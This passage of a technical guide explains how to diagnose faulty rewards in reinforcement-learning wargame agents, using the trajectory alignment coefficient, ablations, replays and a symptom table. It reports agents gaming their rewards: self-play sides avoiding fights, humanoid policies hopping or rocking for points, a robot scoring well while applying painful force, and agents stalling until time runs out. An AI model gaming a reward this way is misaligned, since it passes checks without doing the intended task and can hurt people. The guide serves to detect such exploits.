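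Self-play evaluations should count draws separately, because two sides that learn to avoid fighting average a result of zero, the same as two sides that fight and win equally often. *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, a student project at Stanford, tried rewards that penalised losses more heavily or added penalties for actions. Both increased the number of games that ran out of time. In several failed runs, the two sides learned to preserve their scores together instead of forcing a decisive result.

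Recording all this takes little time or storage. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for competing teams of agents, reports that 7,200 games with full measurements took 834 seconds and 392 megabytes on one graphics card, compared with 488 seconds and 40 megabytes with only the most important measurements. But the full set has 11,192 columns. If two agents played identically and the designer tested every column at the usual 5% significance level, about 560 would appear to differ by chance. The designer should choose a few measurements in advance and treat surprises in the others as ideas for new tests.

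### Check a new reward on recorded games

Once the measurements reveal a problem, the designer can test a revised reward on existing games before training another agent. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, compared a reward's ranking of recorded games with an expert's. The expert looks at pairs of games and picks the better one in each, and the software checks which game earns the higher discounted return. The coefficient is

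TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

The five microRTS plans from the weighting example can stand in for recorded games, again without discounting. If the expert prefers any win to a draw and any draw to a loss, eight pairs have a clear preference. The original Gym-μRTS weights rank six of them correctly but place the winning rush below both the long draw and the long loss, so the score is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. With the intermediate weights divided by 20, all eight pairs are ranked correctly and the score is 1. The designer should look at the pairs as well as the score, because the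 two that the original weights get wrong could teach the agent not to attack.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the method with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who each tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander. Five saw only the returns of the recorded games, while six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with rewards from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the target in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other group. The groups were very small, and results varied widely within them. Tuning was still laborious for the practitioners who saw the coefficient, who changed the weights 44 times on average.

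Recorded games may not include a strategy that exploits the reward, so the designer can write a simple bot that plays it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this with simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether the training or the reward was responsible, the researchers wrote simple policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These earned about as much, so the problem was in the reward, not the training.

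For microRTS, the designer could write a bot that harvests and defends its base but never attacks. If this bot earns more composite reward than a bot that wins, the reward favours the wrong plan, regardless of the learning algorithm. If it earns less, the result is less informative, because another bad plan may still earn more than the winning bot.

### Remove one term and retrain

An ablation shows what a term contributes when the other terms are present. The designer trains one group of agents with the full reward and another without the term, using the same seeds, opponents and number of steps. The comparison should use the win rate against fixed opponents and the measurements of play, because the composite return falls automatically when a term is removed.

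If two reward terms overlap, removing either one alone may make no difference. For example, an agent might learn to gather resources if it is rewarded for either harvesting or returning them, but fail to learn if both rewards are removed. The designer should therefore test an agent trained without both terms before dropping them.

One run per version is not enough to compare rewards, because a single run can be misleading. In *Territory Paint Wars*, the win rate rose from 77.1% to 87.1% when the win/loss reward was removed. This improvement is plausible because the remaining rewards, for gaining and locking territory, closely matched the aim of the game. But each version was run only once, and both runs used the same seed. Straka and colleagues found large differences between seeds in their Generals.io comparison.

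The result can also depend on how long the runs last. The Generals.io potential looked harmful at first and helpful later, but by the end the best run without it was rated above two of the four runs with it. The designer should therefore compare whole training curves rather than only their final points.

Leaving out a term can also change the style of play, as leaving out the potential did in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*. Win counts alone would not show that change.

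Ablations take a lot of training time. Gym-μRTS has five intermediate reward terms, and Huang and colleagues needed 63 hours to train their best agent. At that rate, testing the full reward and five versions that each omit one of these terms, with four seeds each, would take 1,512 hours, or 63 days on one machine like theirs. Designers can use the log to choose which terms to remove first.

An option that takes less compute is to continue training an already trained agent, once with the term and once without it. This tests whether the term still matters, but not whether the agent needed it to learn the behavior. An agent that learned to harvest because of a reward may keep harvesting after the reward is removed if harvesting helps it win.

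### Change one command in the same position

Some agents can be tested directly without retraining. Leenders and colleagues froze their microRTS agent to find out which commands changed how it played. They opened every game with the same commands. Between ticks 250 and 900, as soon as the agent had a base, a barracks, at least four workers and a combat unit, they gave it one of two sets of commands. The reference commands were to hold its economy steady, produce light units, defend and keep its workers at home. The other set changed one of these four commands.

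The two games in each pair used the same random seeds. Against CoacAI, all 40 pairs were identical up to the new command. Droplet and ObiBotKenobi behave randomly from the start, and only 1 of 67 pairs against them reached the same position. Those games can be compared only on average, not as true pairs.

The agent fully followed the command to produce heavy units, and so lost games against CoacAI that it would otherwise have won. With the same command, it won all six games against Droplet, so the effect of following a command can depend on the opponent.

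The commands to attack and to harass with workers had no measurable effect. For the attack command, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the army's position ran from −0.017 to +0.006, on a scale from its own base (0) to the enemy's (1). For the harass command, the interval for the change in the share of workers in the enemy half ran from −6.7 to +2.3 percentage points. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large effect.

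The success rates in training had hidden this because the software gave commands mostly when they were easy to fulfil, normal play already met some of them, and commands without an effect became rare. The log of an ordinary reward term can mislead similarly. Total attacks may rise because enemies come to the agent's base more often, or because the agent fights at the same rate but survives longer. If the agent rarely reaches positions where the term should change its behaviour, the average is weak evidence of how it plays in them.

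The designer can't run exactly the same test on an agent without commands, but can start two games from one saved position and change something else. If the agent harvests everything before it builds an army, for example, the designer could empty the mines in one game. If the agent then starts producing units at once, it could already produce them and was delaying. This doesn't prove that the harvesting reward caused the delay, because empty mines prevent further harvesting under any reward.

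### Watch replays

Replays can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure, such as StarCraft II units leaving the area where the agent controlled them, but they are less reliable for judging quantities. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores for robot arms (0.78), but only weakly for robots assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). One robot scored well at scratching a patient's arm even though it pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, a force large enough to cause severe pain but hard to see in a video.

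The raters also agreed more on whether the robot had completed the task (0.83) than on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but people judging whether a strategy looks "balanced" may well disagree similarly. They should agree on a definition first and rate the games without knowing which reward produced them.

The measurements help in choosing which games to watch. A random sample shows typical play, but faults in the reward are most likely to show up in the longest games and in the losses with the highest composite return. Huang and colleagues recorded their agents playing against every bot in their test pool, so others can see how the agents lost as well as how often.

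### Telling a bad reward from other causes

The causes can be hard to separate, as in the best Gym-μRTS agent's losses to Droplet. The agent kept rebuilding its barracks until it ran out of resources, which Huang and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar opponents. If the first barracks survived, the agent usually won.

The reward may still have contributed to the rebuilding, and not only through the 0.2 for each attempt. A surviving barracks lets the agent produce combat units worth 4 each, so rebuilding is attractive if the agent expects the next barracks to survive, as they nearly always did in training. The reward could have made a barracks valuable, while a lack of experience with losing barracks made the agent too optimistic about keeping the next one.

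Later results support the researchers' explanation. Leenders and colleagues trained two agents with the same 0.2 reward for ordering a building. Neither trained against Droplet, but each won 96% of its games against Droplet on the same map, so the building reward alone does not cause the failure. These agents had trained against more varied opponents, but they also received a much smaller reward for combat units, which could have helped them win.

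Two retraining experiments would distinguish between the causes. One would keep the opponents and lower the rewards for buildings and combat units. The other would keep the reward and start some training games just after the agent has lost its first barracks. Starting games there avoids training against Droplet, which slows games by searching ahead for good moves. If only the second experiment stops the habit, the cause was a lack of experience.

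An agent that plays well on its training map can also fail on a different one. Leenders and colleagues tested the published Gym-μRTS agent on two maps where the bases stood in different positions. It lost every game, even against a bot that moves mostly at random. The agent had trained on a single map, and a better reward would not have prepared it for base positions it never saw.

In other cases, the agent lacks information. In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the critic's prediction of the landing reward stayed flat near the end of the game. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. The prediction improved when the agent could also observe how long ago the spacecraft had stopped moving.

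Gym-μRTS may have a similar gap. The agent sees each cell's hit points, resources, owner, unit type and current order, but no clock, so it can't tell directly whether a draw is 10 ticks away or 1,000. If such an agent fails to hurry near the end of a game, the designer should add the remaining time to its observations before raising the reward for winning.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
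|---|---|---|
| Composite return and win rate both stay near zero | Rewards are too rare, or the inputs or learning settings are faulty | Train on one easy term, such as harvesting. If that fails too, look for a fault outside the reward. |
| Composite return rises but the win rate does not | Intermediate rewards outweigh winning, or the agent is still learning the basics | Calculate the reward of a scripted bot that never attacks and of one that wins. If the winner earns more, train longer. |
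| Runs have similar composite returns but different win rates | Different strategies earn similar rewards, or the runs play one strategy with different skill | Compare army composition, worker counts and attack times for each run. |
| Many games run out of time | Stalling pays, or the agent can't finish a game | Start games one or two moves from a win. An agent that can win but waits probably has a reason to stall. |
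| The agent harvests everything before building an army | The reward favours this order, or the agent has not discovered a better one | Calculate the discounted return of both build orders. If early production earns more, the agent needs more exploration or guidance. |
| The agent wins in training but loses elsewhere | It has adapted to its training opponents, or to one map or side | Play familiar opponents on new maps, and new opponents on familiar maps. |
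| The agent repeats an action that keeps failing | Each attempt earns reward, or the agent has little experience of the position | Retrain without the reward in one group, and with more games from that position in another. |
| A term's total is high but play seems unchanged | Normal play already earns the reward, or the term matters only in rare positions | Retrain without the term, then compare both agents from the same saved positions, including rare ones. |
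| The agent avoids fights | Penalties for losses are too high, or fighting would lose the game | Let a scripted bot attack from the same positions. If it often wins, retrain with lower penalties. |
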